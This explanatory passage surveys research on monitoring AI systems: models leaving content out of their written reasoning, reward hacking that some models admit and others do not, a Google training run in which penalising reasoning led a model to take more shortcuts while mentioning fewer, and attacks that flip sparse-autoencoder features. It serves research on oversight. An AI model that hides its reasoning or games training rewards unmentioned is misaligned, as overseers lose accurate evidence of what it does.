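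The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use, without explicit instructions. The ability can also go unnoticed for a long time. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

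In the institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitoring often means having one AI system read another's actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so the reviewer may itself be a language model.

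Models also differ in how openly they write about what they are doing. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 experiment in which two models learned to cheat after being trained in settings that rewarded it. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" beforehand, but Kimi did not. A reviewer who had learned to look for such remarks in GPT-OSS would have missed the same behaviour in Kimi. An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but its absence is only weak evidence against it.

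### A penalty that hid shortcuts at Google

Training can make this silence more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, or earning a high training score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes its tests because it recognises them.

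The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its researchers analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Terms for shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although there were only two runs.

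Anyone who monitored this model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that open discussion of shortcuts had fallen by more than half and that the problem was going away, when it was growing. The number of suspicious words fell by 61%, but the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell much less. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the signs in the solutions, 126 at the end, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

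The same figures show that after such training, clean-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut. If 10% of solutions were shortcuts at the start and 12.6% at the end, and the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken, the share of shortcuts among solutions with nothing suspicious in the reasoning would have risen from 1.2% to 5%.

Training changed the explanation but left the behaviour in place, as gradient penalties on image classifiers can also do. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An engineer who finds a shortcut in the reasoning would do better to change the task or the scoring so that the shortcut is no longer rewarded, and keep the reasoning as evidence.

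### Features that one word can change

Reading features from the activations avoids the model's own account altogether. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = φ(W h + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and the function φ sets most entries of z to zero. Engineers train the autoencoder so that a second set of learned numbers can rebuild h from z. Each entry of z is one feature. People or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and a reviewer then sees the labels of the features that are active on a given text.

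Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this list is stable. They used three open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and texts of 5 to 30 tokens. Each attack replaced one token or added one at the end. The researchers used gradients to shortlist tokens, tried them, and measured what share of the most active features stayed the same.

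On Gemma 2 9B, the attack reduced the overlap with the original list to roughly 20% to 30%. It could also nearly double the overlap with the list for an unrelated text. The researchers could switch off about 90% of the individual active features they targeted. But they consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation, probably because many of these never activate.

The model itself changed much less, so the feature list is unstable by the test used for heatmaps. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one chosen concept, such as whether a request is harmful, directly from the activations. After the attack, the share of texts on which a probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases not at all.

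A probe may therefore be more dependable than the feature list for a concept the reviewer can name in advance. However, the attacks targeted only the features, so the test doesn't show how well a probe would withstand an attack aimed at it. The main reason to use a feature list is to find concepts that nobody thought of, which a probe can't do.

Ordinary rewording did less damage. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one token replaced by a synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the most active features remained among the most active. None of the individual features they tracked, which included the most strongly active ones, switched on or off. A reviewer who reads only the top few labels can therefore rely on them fairly safely when a text has been innocently reworded, but not when an attacker has changed it.

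### Rare features and paraphrases

A paraphrase is a harder test than a synonym because it can change every word. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a feature's sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the wider of two autoencoders, common features, active at least half the time, had a sensitivity of 0.956. Rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, had a sensitivity of only 0.585, so a rare feature that was active on a text was inactive on the paraphrase about two times in five.

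This happens because the autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.01 and 1.00. If a paraphrase lowers the third score by 0.02, the fourth feature replaces the third, even though the evidence for either has hardly changed. LIME's all-or-nothing patches cause the same problem in heatmaps.

Raising k lets in more features with nearly equal scores, so the cutoff becomes more crowded. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with different values of k and found:

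| Features kept (k) | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare features | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Examples with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

The total number of features the autoencoder could choose from made little difference. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A reviewer could therefore treat closeness to the cutoff as a warning, without writing any paraphrases.

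Autoencoders are usually scored on how accurately they rebuild the activations, and this score improved as k rose. An engineer who chose k by this score would have made the rare features less reliable. Those features may matter most to a medical reviewer, since a feature for an unusual disease is rare. Some rare features, however, respond to a particular spelling or phrase and should switch off when that wording is gone.

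Huang and colleagues also tested a repair, training the autoencoder on pairs of texts and paraphrases so that features active on the original would still rank above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little loss elsewhere.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It looked for features that distinguish texts showing a personality trait from contrasting texts, then used a language model to paraphrase all 500 pairs for each trait. The selected features for all five traits still passed the selection test. The feature for conscientiousness, for example, was active on 349 texts with the trait and 20 without it. The feature for openness passed more narrowly, with 208 against 113.

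This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, because a feature can separate two large groups of texts on average and still be missing from many individual texts. The researchers chose these features because they separated the groups well. Such features could be more reliable for comparing thousands of conversations than for judging a single one.

Reviewers may also read that a feature is "stable" because it reappears when engineers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point. This doesn't show that the feature survives a change of wording, but it does bear on how easy the feature is to interpret. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that reappeared were about 4.5 times as likely as other features to have a description that perfectly predicted which new texts would activate them. Features that did not reappear more often responded to fragments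 of words. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that properties measured in a single training run can predict which features will reappear, so engineers may not have to train several autoencoders to find them.

### Robust training and language-model features

Robust training makes an image network's features easier to recognise. It is not yet known whether it would do the same for language models, and most of the evidence comes from toy networks. Gorton and Lewis saw superposition drop in those networks. If the same happened in a language model, its features would overlap less and its activations might be easier to separate into distinct concepts.

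*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarially trained toy networks represented fewer features. They dropped the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had described, and the remaining features overlapped less simply because there were fewer of them. A language model trained this way might be easier to interpret partly because it no longer uses some real evidence. The paper leaves open whether less superposition would make real models noticeably more interpretable.

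*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, and that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity. A large language model performs a huge range of tasks, so it is hard to predict from small networks whether adversarial training would reduce its superposition.

A direct experiment would train two otherwise identical language models, one of them adversarially, fit the same kind of autoencoder to each, and repeat the one-token and paraphrase tests. People would also have to label the features without knowing which model they came from. Until someone runs this experiment, the best-supported way to make features more stable is to train the autoencoder on paraphrases, as Huang and colleagues did. This stabilises the explanation but leaves the language model's robustness unchanged.

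### How small is a small change to a text?

Much of the procedure for testing image explanations also applies to text. A reviewer can check whether the explanation changes while the answer stays the same, and can make controlled edits, such as changing a loan applicant's race in the prompt. As with LIME, the reviewer first needs to repeat the unmodified case, because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random and may word its reasoning differently each time.

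The image methods also depend on a measure of distance, and text has no agreed equivalent. If an attack changes each pixel by less than one brightness level, most people would accept that the change is too small to matter. For text, Li and colleagues used edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. They had to assume that meaning changes roughly in proportion to that number.

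This assumption easily fails for single sentences. Changing "The right lung shows no nodule" to "The right lung shows a nodule" replaces one word and reverses the finding. Rewriting the original as "There is nothing resembling a nodule on the right" changes most of the words but keeps nearly the same meaning. One token is also a large part of a short text. In the 5- to 10-token news headlines that Li and colleagues attacked, it was 10% to 20% of the input.

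Results for different explanations are hard to compare without a common measure of how much the input changed. Replacing a word with a synonym left about 70% of the active features in place, while adding random noise left less than 30% of the most important pixels in place in the heatmaps tested by Ghorbani and colleagues. This doesn't mean the features are more stable, because nobody can say whether replacing a word is a larger or smaller change than adding noise to a photograph. The local Lipschitz ratio has the same problem, since it divides by the size of the input change. Certificates for text can count altered words, as *EnsembleSHAP* does, but the count doesn't distinguish a word replaced by a synonym from one replaced by "not".

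Written reasoning needs a second measure, which tracks whether the explanation itself has changed. Reviewers can compare two heatmaps pixel by pixel, but two paragraphs can express the same reason in different words, or look almost identical while giving different reasons. Someone has to judge whether the reason has changed, and if that judge is another language model, its mistakes will affect the result.

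Adversarial explanations have no obvious counterpart in text either. An attack on a robust image network can make a photograph look slightly more like a truck at each step, but text can only change by whole tokens.

Reviewers can make their tests reproducible by reporting exactly what they changed. For a model that summarises X-ray reports, they could give separate results for replacing one word with a synonym, paraphrasing the full text and reversing a finding. The summary and its explanation should change in meaning when a finding is reversed, but not when only the wording changes. A radiologist should check a sample of the paraphrases, because a small change of wording in a medical report can alter the diagnosis.
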